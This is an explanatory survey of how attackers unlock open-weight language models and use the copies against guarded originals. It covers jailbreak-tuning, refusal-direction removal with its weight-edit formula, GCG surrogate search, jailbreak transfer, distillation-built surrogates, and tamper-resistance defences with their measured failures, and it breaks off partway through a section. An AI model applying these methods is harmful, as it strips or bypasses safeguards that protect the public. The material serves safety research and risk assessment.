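# Using a deliberately corrupted copy of a model to attack the original

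## What is a corrupted copy, and what would an attacker want it for?

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who can change them can change what the model does. Some developers publish the weights of their models so anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples of these open-weight models. Other models are closed, and people outside the company can reach them only through its service. A corrupted copy is a copy or close relative of the model under attack, with weights that someone has changed to help the attack. The model under attack is called the original, or target.

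After first training a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to adjust its weights. Safety training is fine-tuning that changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. External safeguards, such as filters and monitors that check inputs and outputs, run separately from the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a person who holds the weights can trivially disable the filter, and can undo any model's safety training with enough further fine-tuning. The result is an unlocked model, which no longer refuses requests but keeps most of its ability. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which are versions without refusal training, for their own tests.

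People without a model's weights have to rely on jailbreaks, inputs that make the model do what its safety training should prevent. How hard that is depends on the attacker's access, which *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker sees the weights and everything the model computes from them. With black-box access, she can send prompts and read the replies. With no-box access, she has no contact with the target before the attack and gets no information from it to guide the attack. When the target offers only black-box or no-box access, a copy can serve as a surrogate, a stand-in to which she has white-box access. An attack developed on the surrogate has transferred if it also works on the target.

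Researchers usually report the attack success rate. For N adversarial prompts x₁ to x_N and a model f, Tan and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ Judge(f(xᵢ))

where Judge gives 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The judge is usually another language model, so a success rate depends partly on how strict that model is.

### Why attack the original at all?

An unlocked copy of a model answers whatever its owner asks. Why would the owner also attack the original, which still refuses harmful requests and may have filters that record the attempt?

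Capability is one reason, since the strongest models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag looks somewhat longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Gaps of this size give an attacker a real but temporary motive. If the trend holds, an attacker who can wait half a year or so may only have to download and unlock an open model that matches today's best closed one.

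An attacker may also target the original for reasons unrelated to its capability. A bank's assistant might run on an ordinary open model and still be worth attacking because it can look up accounts, which the attacker's copy can't do even though it has the same weights. The original may also serve other people. Someone who wants a company's chatbot to mislead its customers gains nothing by getting a private copy to mislead him.

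Where none of this applies, all the danger comes from the copy. Its owner can get the answer directly from the unlocked model, so no attack has to transfer to the original, and the original's filters make no difference. The developer also can't take the weights back. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month and which OpenAI has no reliable way to recall.

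### The "evil twin"

In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, described how a bad actor could disable a model's safeguards and create an "evil twin" that is "equally capable, but with no ethical or legal bounds". A fuller paper that July, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), said that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its evil twin too, until somebody invents safeguards that survive tampering. This applies to closed models as well as open-weight ones, because several companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. The FAR.AI team unlocked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in this way.

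The evidence that such a twin will comply is strong. The team used StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful requests in which a judge model scores whether each answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. Their most effective method scored close to the maximum on every model they tested with the full set of attacks.

There is less evidence for "equally capable." The team gave four OpenAI models a general-knowledge exam called MMLU before and after unlocking them. Three kept roughly their old scores and GPT-4.1 mini got worse. The tests did not cover whether the harmful answers were correct or complete, which Murphy and colleagues list among the paper's limitations. This matters because a damaged model can still score high on harmfulness. In the February work, one unlocked version of a DeepSeek model scored above 93% after it had stopped reasoning altogether and its answers had become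 significantly worse. A developer deciding what to release can sensibly assume that an unlocked copy would be equally capable, but this has only partly been measured.

The formulation also leaves out attacks on the original. FAR.AI's threat model is direct misuse, in which the twin itself helps with the crime. A twin made through a company's fine-tuning service would be an awkward tool for attacking its original, because the weights stay with the company. The customer can use the obedient model but can't see inside it, and the company can still check its answers. *Illusory Safety* notes that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks its team used on closed models. A company can't impose such a filter on a model whose weights are open.

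FAR.AI asks developers to run an "evil twin evaluation". In this evaluation, developers test a model before and after safety training, attack it in many ways, including fine-tuning, and then assess the risk assuming the model will help with any request as well as it can.

### How closely related are the copy and the original?

An attacker whose target is the original needs a model that resembles it, though the resemblance can be anything from complete to accidental. Models are siblings if they started from the same weights, were trained on the same data, or had the same teacher model.

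It is complete when a company takes an open model such as gpt-oss-120b and runs it unchanged behind a filter. The attacker then has the same weights she is attacking and can study them for as long as she likes. She lacks knowledge only of the filter and any instructions and tools the company has added.

More often, a company fine-tunes the open model on its own data and keeps the result private. Tan and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which businesses have adapted for customer service, document processing and writing code. The attacker has the open model but not the company's data. Many private models can be made from the same open model, including some made after the attacker starts work.

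Developers also release models in several sizes and sometimes publish the weights of only some. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters (another word for weights), but offered the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only through its service. A larger model may be no more capable, and so no more valuable to an attacker. On Epoch AI's capability index, the July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 146 and Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference well within the margin of error.

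A closed model is more loosely related to an open model from the same company. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed model GPT-5 two days later. The two probably share some data or methods, but outsiders can only guess how much.

Finally, an attacker can use an unrelated model trained to imitate the target. Vicuna, for example, is an open chatbot that its makers trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) prepared jailbreaks on Vicuna and found that they worked much better on OpenAI's GPT models than on Anthropic's Claude. They suggested that this may be because Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT. If they are right, an attacker can create a stand-in for a closed model by training another model on enough of its answers.

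### What a copy can supply

Researchers have tried at least six uses for a copy or near relative, and they call for different kinds of copy.

- **Prompts that transfer.** The attacker works on the copy until a prompt gets past its safety training, then sends the same prompt to the original. A fully unlocked model is of little use for this by itself, because it has no refusals left to get past.
- **An attacker that does not refuse.** One language model can write jailbreaks for another. Tan and colleagues list two methods, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a helper model drafts prompts and revises them in the light of the target's replies. A guarded helper may decline the job, and an unlocked one has no such scruple built in.
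- **Probabilities that steer another model.** A language model writes by giving every possible next word-piece a probability and picking from the likely ones. Someone who can mix a small unlocked model's probabilities into those of a larger model can push the larger one's text towards compliance.
- **Clues to training data.** Passages that an open model has memorised may show what a closed relative learned from.
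- **Data that corrupts a sibling.** A copy with a planted fault can generate text that looks harmless, and a sibling that trains on the text may acquire the fault.
- **A pupil for a stronger model.** The attacker asks a guarded model only harmless questions and trains the unlocked copy on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

In the last case, the guarded original never breaks a rule, and a filter that looks for harmful requests finds none. As with FAR.AI's twin, the copy ends up as the dangerous model, but here it got part of its ability from the original, which the attacker could not unlock.

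### Surrogates before chatbots

Practising on a stand-in is an old idea in computer security, and researchers had worked out most of its logic on malware detectors and image classifiers years before there were chatbots to jailbreak. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered an attacker who knows what type of classifier guards a system but has seen neither the trained classifier nor its training data. She collects similar data and trains a surrogate. Then she alters her malicious file x⁰ by solving

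minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here ĝ(x) is the surrogate's score for how malicious a file x looks, d measures how far x has moved from the attacker's original file, and d_max limits that distance. If the real classifier will answer queries, it is better for her to label her data with its answers, so that the surrogate learns the classifier's errors too. Biggio and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits and on PDF files carrying malware. They noted that a classifier's score means little far from any training data, so a search that reaches such a region may find a file that fools the surrogate but not the real classifier. To counter this, they added a term to the formula that draws x towards files known to be legitimate.

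In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to notice could make a network misclassify an image, and that many of these adversarial images also fooled networks trained separately, even on different images. On handwritten digits, the share that fooled a second network ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Similarity between networks helped, but not equally in both directions. The top figure came from two simple classifiers that differed in a single training setting, and the same pair reached only 11.7% in the opposite direction, where the distortions were smaller.

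An attacker still needed data to train the surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got it from the target. They used the target to label a handful of images and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then used the surrogate to generate new images in the directions where its output changed fastest, and had the target label those too. Adversarial images made on the finished surrogate fooled classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google 84%, 96% and 89% of the time, respectively. Some defences on the target made no difference, because the surrogate did not have them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported that the Amazon and Google attacks took 800 queries each. They also showed that transfer across different types of classifier was strong but very uneven. Decision trees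 misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial images, and deep neural networks between 1% and 38%, depending on the type of model used to make the images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that an attack on one network can work on another because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested a version of this explanation on five large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, and it did not hold up. The directions in which each network was most sensitive were at right angles to those of the others. The networks' boundaries between categories did line up, which at least partly explains why attacks transfer. Surprisingly, the three networks that shared the ResNet design were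 not reliably easier to attack using one another than using the other two.

Liu and colleagues also separated two goals that earlier work had treated as one. They could easily make a second network misread a picture, but they could almost never make it report the particular wrong object they had chosen until they prepared each picture on several surrogates at once. Even then, only 18% of these targeted pictures succeeded against the commercial service Clarifai, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of pictures that fool a second model ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. A jailbreak looks more like the targeted case, because the attacker wants a usable answer to her question and a merely wrong output is useless to her.

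For some years, the method was hard to apply to text. The search used on images can change a pixel by as little as one percent, but a search over text has to jump between whole words or word-pieces. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found a search that worked despite these jumps, and the prompts they prepared on small open models also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, about 2% of the time, Claude.

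## How easily can a copy's safety training be removed, and what ability is left?

Several uses for a copy require an unlocked model. An attacker with open weights can make one in two main ways. She can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, or she can find the pattern of internal activity that leads to refusal and edit the weights so that the model no longer produces that pattern.

### Training the model to comply

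For the first method, the attacker collects requests that the model would refuse, pairs each with a compliant answer, and adjusts the weights until those answers become likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the objective as

minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change to them, xᵢ is everything the model reads before it answers, and aᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. This is the standard fine-tuning objective.

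Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 to 100 harmful examples. Safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, but these few largely undid it, and the models then complied with harmful requests that were not among the examples. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service.

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets weakened it, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones did. In FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues later trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 conversations with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. Its compliance with questions about biological weapons rose from 0% to 86%.

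The most effective form of fine-tuning so far is jailbreak-tuning, the method behind FAR.AI's "evil twin". The attacker adds a jailbreak to each harmful request in the training data, then adds it again to her own requests to the finished model. Murphy and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful data without a jailbreak brought it to about 0.35 on StrongREJECT, where 1 is the maximum. Adding even a harmless style instruction to the requests doubled that score, and real jailbreaks raised it further. The team could not fully explain why. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove refusals almost entirely, and a run on an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on a data-centre chip.

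### Removing the refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers adds to a running list of numbers that represents the text so far. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2024 study of 13 chat models in which Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction largely controls refusal. Adding that direction to the list induced refusals, and removing it suppressed them.

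To find the direction, the attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages its internal activity over each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. She scales the result to length 1 and calls it r. Then she changes each weight matrix W that writes to the running list:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The subtracted term is the part of W's output along r, so the edited layer can't output anything in that direction. This edit is usually called abliteration. It involves no training, and according to Young it takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor.

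### Why so little work is enough

Safety training is easy to remove partly because a model usually refuses in the first few words of its answer. In later work, Qi and other colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes those opening words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour close to what it was. An attacker then only has to change how an answer begins, and the model can continue from what it already knows.

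In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) left the weights unchanged, wrote a compliant opening to the model's reply and let the model continue. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, this raised the attack success rate from 15% to 30%. On Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose only from 13% to 20%, while removing the refusal direction raised it to 85%. They used one fixed opening, and a better one might have worked more often. Even so, the 8B model must be able to refuse even after a compliant start, so its refusals can't depend only on the first words.

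The other part of the explanation is that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place. Young cites an estimate that about 3% of a model's parameters are critical to safety, and that these are separate from the ones that matter for its usefulness. If that is right, an attacker can damage the safety parameters without doing much to the ones that make the model useful.

### What the copy loses

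*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared jailbreak-tuning with direction removal on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them ordinary chat models and three of them versions that reason at length before answering. Jailbreak-tuning removed more refusals on three of the models, and direction removal removed more on the other three. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of StrongREJECT requests that the model refused fell from 98% to 25% after jailbreak-tuning and to 10% after direction removal. On the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, direction removal reduced refusals only from 81% to 71%.

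The two methods differed far more in how much they damaged the models' other abilities. Across seven tests of general ability, the models lost an average of 13.4% of their performance after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% after direction removal. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B was the one exception to this pattern. When Halloran had the models summarise long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points after jailbreak-tuning and fell slightly after direction removal.

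This seems to conflict with the mostly stable MMLU scores that Murphy and colleagues reported. But Halloran tested different models, and the worst damage was to their ability to follow instructions, which MMLU barely measures. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80 to 31 on a test of following instructions, and from 68 to 58 on MMLU. The fine-tuning data may have caused part of the damage, since 98% of it was unrelated text from books, which is poor training for following instructions. An attacker with open weights doesn't need this filler, so she would probably lose less than 13.4%.

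Her choice of fine-tuning method also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The original models averaged 74.7 across four tests of ability. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered the average to 68.5. It needed only 13 examples to seriously compromise Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. ORPO, which trains the model to prefer a compliant answer over a refusal, removed the most safety training and was the only method that worked on Google's Gemma 2. It was also one of the least damaging to ability, leaving the average at 73.6.

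An attacker can also make several copies and keep only those that retain most of their ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, trying many variants of each, and keeping only copies that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 21 models still scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of them. When the team dropped the limit on lost ability and sought only the highest harmfulness score, one copy of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

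Multiple-choice exams can miss subtler damage. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning left Llama models' exam scores almost unchanged but typically lowered their scores on open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Direction removal did not materially change either score. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) recommends monitoring school mathematics after direction removal, because a small disturbance early in a calculation can spoil everything after it. Direction removal can also reduce a model's general ability. Young adapted one version of it to the internal design of Gemma 4 31B, which lowered refusals by a further 20 percentage points but also lowered the model's average ability by 21 points.

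### The safety gap

If removing refusals leaves knowledge intact, the danger of an unlocked copy should depend on how much the original knew. Dombrowski and colleagues set out to measure this. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards, and they estimate those capabilities as

accuracy on hazardous knowledge × compliance with dangerous requests

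They measured accuracy with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they wrote a separate set of openly dangerous questions and counted how often the model answered. The table gives their biology results for Llama models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last two columns show the product of their accuracy and compliance figures.

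| Llama model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, unlocked | Product, original | Product, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Accuracy barely changed when the team removed the safeguards. The original models scored close to zero at almost every size, so a developer who tested only those would not see risk grow with model size. The unlocked models' scores doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Direction removal exposed even more where the team could apply it, with compliance at 98% for the 8B model and 99% for the 70B.

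Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models follow the trend less closely. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous biology questions before fine-tuning and with fewer afterwards. The gap is wide in the 32B and 72B models, but about the same size in both.

The product is a rough measure because it multiplies knowledge shown on harmless questions by willingness to answer dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so the numbers are weak evidence about how much help an attacker would get, though they are good evidence that larger models have more ability for her to unlock.

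### Are newer models harder to unlock?

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers might since have made refusals sturdier. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer release from the same family. The study compared the basic form of direction removal with several refinements, and with a newer technique called ARA that doesn't look for a direction at all. ARA adjusts the weights so that a layer's output on harmful prompts comes to resemble its output on harmless ones. A judge model then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. These are the results for the larger newer models:

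| Model | Refusals, original | After basic direction removal | After the best edit in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90% | 74% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84% | 68% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 29% | 4% |

Basic direction removal now fails on some models, and it did nothing on Gemma 4. For each of these models, some other edit worked, though the most effective edit varied between model families. Young found no general trend of removal becoming harder in newer generations. The exact figures are uncertain because each edit of the larger models was run only once, and repeat runs on the smaller models varied a good deal. The figures may well understate what an attacker can do. Young also tested unlocked models that the public had already released. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused only 1.4% of the prompts, and its average ability was within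 one percentage point of the original's.

### Can developers make weights resist tampering?

One reply to all this is that developers trained these models to refuse but did not train them to go on refusing after someone changes the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do so, and most try to make harmful retraining hard. A method called TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after such an attack. SEAM aims to make the attack backfire. Fine-tuning moves the weights along a gradient, the direction of change that most improves the answers in the training data. SEAM's training reduces

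L = sim(∇L_harmful, ∇L_benign)

where sim measures how closely two gradients point the same way, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Once they are opposed, each step towards harmful answers is a step away from general ability, and the attacker ends up with a compliant but useless model.

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal when its refusals are removed. This addresses the cause of the safety gap. Hossain and colleagues didn't test safeguards of this kind, so the failures described below aren't evidence against them. Filtering probably works better against weapons that depend on specialised facts than against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. An attacker who has the missing material could also try to train the model on it. Filtering differs from "unlearning", in which a developer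 tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning restored unlearned abilities.

A more recent idea is to leave most of the weights open and protect a small part. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a fixed component after the model's last main layer. For an internal state h, it computes

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h

Huang and colleagues choose W so that hW is close to zero whenever h comes from a harmful example. Every term of the gradient passing back through this component contains hW or its transposed counterpart hWᵀ, so for harmful examples the gradient vanishes and the earlier layers learn nothing. A second component undoes the distortion, so the model's ordinary answers stay the same. In six tests, fine-tuning on harmful data left the attack success rate near its starting level. However, Huang and colleagues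 exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected component, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is true only if the developer can lock the component in place, for example by encrypting it. The component also seems unlikely to stop direction removal, because it works by blocking gradients and direction removal doesn't use them.

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found the same weakness in the retraining defences. Their main tests covered TAR and SEAM. They also tested RepNoise, which tries to erase the model's internal representations of harmful material, and Vaccine and Booster, which train the model to withstand the disturbance that harmful fine-tuning causes. All five lowered the success of fine-tuning attacks, by up to 26 percentage points in TAR's case, but remained vulnerable to direction removal. On three sets of harmful requests, a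 Llama 3.1 8B model protected by SEAM complied with at most 2% of each set before direction removal, and with 73%, 96% and 93% afterwards.

Those figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edits of the model and counted a request as answered if any edited version answered it. With one edit chosen in advance, the SEAM model complied with 58%, 84% and 8% of requests in the three sets. With ten, compliance rose back to 70% or more on all three.

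TAR held up better. On the first set of requests, compliance rose only from 5% to 26%. On the third, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the same attack, so TAR's strength there is unclear. The protection also made the model less capable. The TAR model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the unprotected one, and Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss in a TAR model that its developers had released. This loss of ability accounts for part of the added safety, and few developers would want to release a model this weakened.

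Some defences specifically target direction removal. Young cites one that spreads the refusal over more of the answer. Direction removal lowered refusals by at most 10% in models with this defence, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. Kuo and colleagues built another, which simulates direction removal during training. On Llama 3.1 8B it cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall protection in their study, but the attacks still succeeded 67% and 43% of the time. An attacker can choose a technique the developer did not prepare for. Hossain and colleagues tested a model trained to resist removal of its refusal direction, and at least one of their nine attacks still worked on it.

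These defences may still help against careless users or attackers with little data. When Hossain and colleagues limited the harmful share of the training data to 2% and kept the training short, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3 8B's post-attack harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. No setting of the defence made much difference against a full-strength attack.

For now, an attacker can expect to unlock almost any open-weight model for a few dollars of computing, and with a well-chosen method the model will lose little of its ability. In a few tests, unlocked models scored slightly higher than the originals, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be because safety training had held back some of their ability. Unlocking adds no new knowledge, so a copy of a weak model remains weak unless the attacker trains it further on the skills she wants, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to see how dangerous it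 could become.

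## When does an attack found on a copy work on the original?

An attacker who needs the original itself to comply has to find an input that gets past its safety training. If she can't see inside the original, she can search for that input on a surrogate and then try it on the original. Researchers had earlier used this method, called surrogate search, against malware detectors and image classifiers.

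### Searching where the internals are visible

A refusal from a chatbot tells the attacker that her prompt failed, but not how close it came or which word to change. If she has a model's weights on her own computer, she can measure both. Zou and colleagues' 2023 search is called GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient. It starts from a harmful request and a piece of text y with which a compliant answer might begin. It then looks for a version x of the request that makes y as likely as possible:

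maximise over x: p(y | x; θ)

Here θ is the surrogate's weights. The program adds a string of word-pieces to the request, uses the gradient to guess which replacements would raise the probability, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished string is often gibberish. Tan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per prompt to do this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The search uses information only from the surrogate, so the prompt isn't guaranteed to work on any other model.

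Some later methods also try to make refusals less likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, score a candidate input e as

r(e) = average log p(answer | e) − average log p(refusal | e)

where the averages run over sample openings of each kind. On a fully unlocked model this score is high before the search has changed anything, so an attacker usually searches on a model that still refuses.

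### Evidence against easy transfer

Zou and colleagues' success against ChatGPT and Bard suggested that such strings transfer easily between models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent, so a string's success on one model was weak evidence that it would work on another.

Transfer was worse still for images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text. They adjusted a picture, pixel by pixel, to minimise

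L(image) = −Σ log p(harmful answer | harmful question, image)

where the sum runs over many pairs of questions and answers and over every model under attack. A single picture could then unlock answers to a wide range of harmful questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues prepared pictures to jailbreak 30 models, one at a time. The method always worked on the model they attacked, but they found little or no transfer to any other model, even when the two models shared the same vision component or the same language model. Attacking several surrogates at once had helped Liu and colleagues fool image classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried that too. Their new pictures jailbroke eight models at once but still failed on models outside the group.

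They then tested four more closely related models. All four started from identical weights and trained on the same data, but three also trained on some additional data. They prepared a picture using the model without the additional data, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were. The picture raised this score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three models, and to about 87.5% on the model used to prepare it.

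Small differences in training could remove even this partial success. A picture prepared on a model after one pass through its training data had lost most of its effect by the time the same model had made three passes, scoring about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack. The picture did not transfer at all to another sibling that started from the same weights but was trained in two stages instead of one. The team got strong transfer only by attacking eight very close siblings together and testing the picture on a ninth, and this also failed when the ninth was the two-stage model.

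If text behaved the same way, a company that fine-tuned an open model on its own data would be at little risk from people who held the original weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) offers a reason text is different. All language models take in text, so an attacker can give two models the same words. A picture, however, first passes through a component that converts it into the internal number format of one particular language model. Components trained separately may use quite different formats, so a picture tuned to exploit one may have no effect on another.

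An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), describes several tests of this idea. The researchers jailbroke language models by directly changing their internal representations, but the same changes did not transfer to other models. Attacks of this kind also failed to transfer between image classifiers, although ordinary adversarial images often do. The researchers also found that these attacks can transfer between vision-language models if the models' internal formats are similar enough.

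Removing the refusal direction changes a model's internals, so an attacker can't do it to a model she can only prompt. She has to turn what she learns from her copy into text. Wu and colleagues' method has the same extra step, because it searches over continuous numbers inside the surrogate, and these have to be converted into an ordinary prompt before the result can be tried on other models.

### Which models share weaknesses?

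Even with text, some pairs of models share jailbreaks and others don't. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, looked for what the successful pairs had in common. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with the 313 harmful requests in the full version of StrongREJECT to make 10,329 inputs. Pairing each model as the source with each of the other 19 as the target gave 380 pairs.

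A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it drew more harmful answers from the source model and when the two models had more similar internal representations. To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models the same harmless prompts and compared their representations at one layer. The similarity score was rarely above 0.5, even for closely matched pairs.

Transfer also depended on the type of jailbreak. Role-play prompts transferred much more often than prompts with the request written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language prompts exploit something that models represent in similar ways, while cipher prompts depend on quirks of one model.

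Their data also show how uncertain a single test of transfer is. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. An attacker who can try a prompt several times will therefore succeed more often than a study that samples one answer suggests. Studies can also overstate an attack's success, because weak judges often count an answer as a success when the model doesn't refuse but says nothing harmful.

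A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, such as two developers using the same safety data. To test this, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. They used distillation, training the surrogate to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions only. Since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, they also trained the surrogate on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing.

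In all three pairs that they tried, similarity rose sharply early in the training and then levelled off. The largest rise, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when Qwen2.5 14B imitated a larger Gemma 2 model. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. To measure transfer, they used

T(τ) = average success on the target of all prompts with strength ≥ τ on the surrogate

and tried a range of values for τ. Transfer improved at every value in all three pairs. It improved both for the standard set of jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers had optimised on the surrogate.

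This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer, though it comes from only three pairs of models and one kind of optimised attack. Transfer also didn't track measured similarity exactly during training. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while an answer depends on the whole model.

The result means that an attacker can create some of the similarity herself. She can't compute the similarity score for a closed model, because she can't see its representations, but she can ask it thousands of harmless questions and train a surrogate on the replies. ShadowBreak, a 2024 attack, had already used this approach, with prompts prepared on a local imitation of the target. A filter for harmful requests would detect none until the attacker sent the finished prompt.

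Imitation helps less when the models are already related. When Angell and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one, the similarity between the two barely changed. Small models in a family often learn from the larger ones or from the same data, so they may already have most of the similarity that imitation could produce.

### From a public parent to a private fine-tune

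An attacker's copy is likely to be most closely related to its target when the target is a company's fine-tuned version of an open model. Tan and colleagues studied this case with no-box access, the hardest condition for the attacker. The attacker still needs to know which open model the company started from. Companies sometimes announce this, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that can identify the original model from the fine-tuned model's answers with over 90% accuracy.

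Some prompts that jailbreak the parent also jailbreak its fine-tuned descendants, and some don't. Tan and colleagues asked whether they could tell the two kinds apart by looking only at the parent. They fine-tuned the parent on ordinary public datasets to make several surrogates for the private model. They then prepared jailbreaks on the parent, tried them on each surrogate and recorded which ones still worked.

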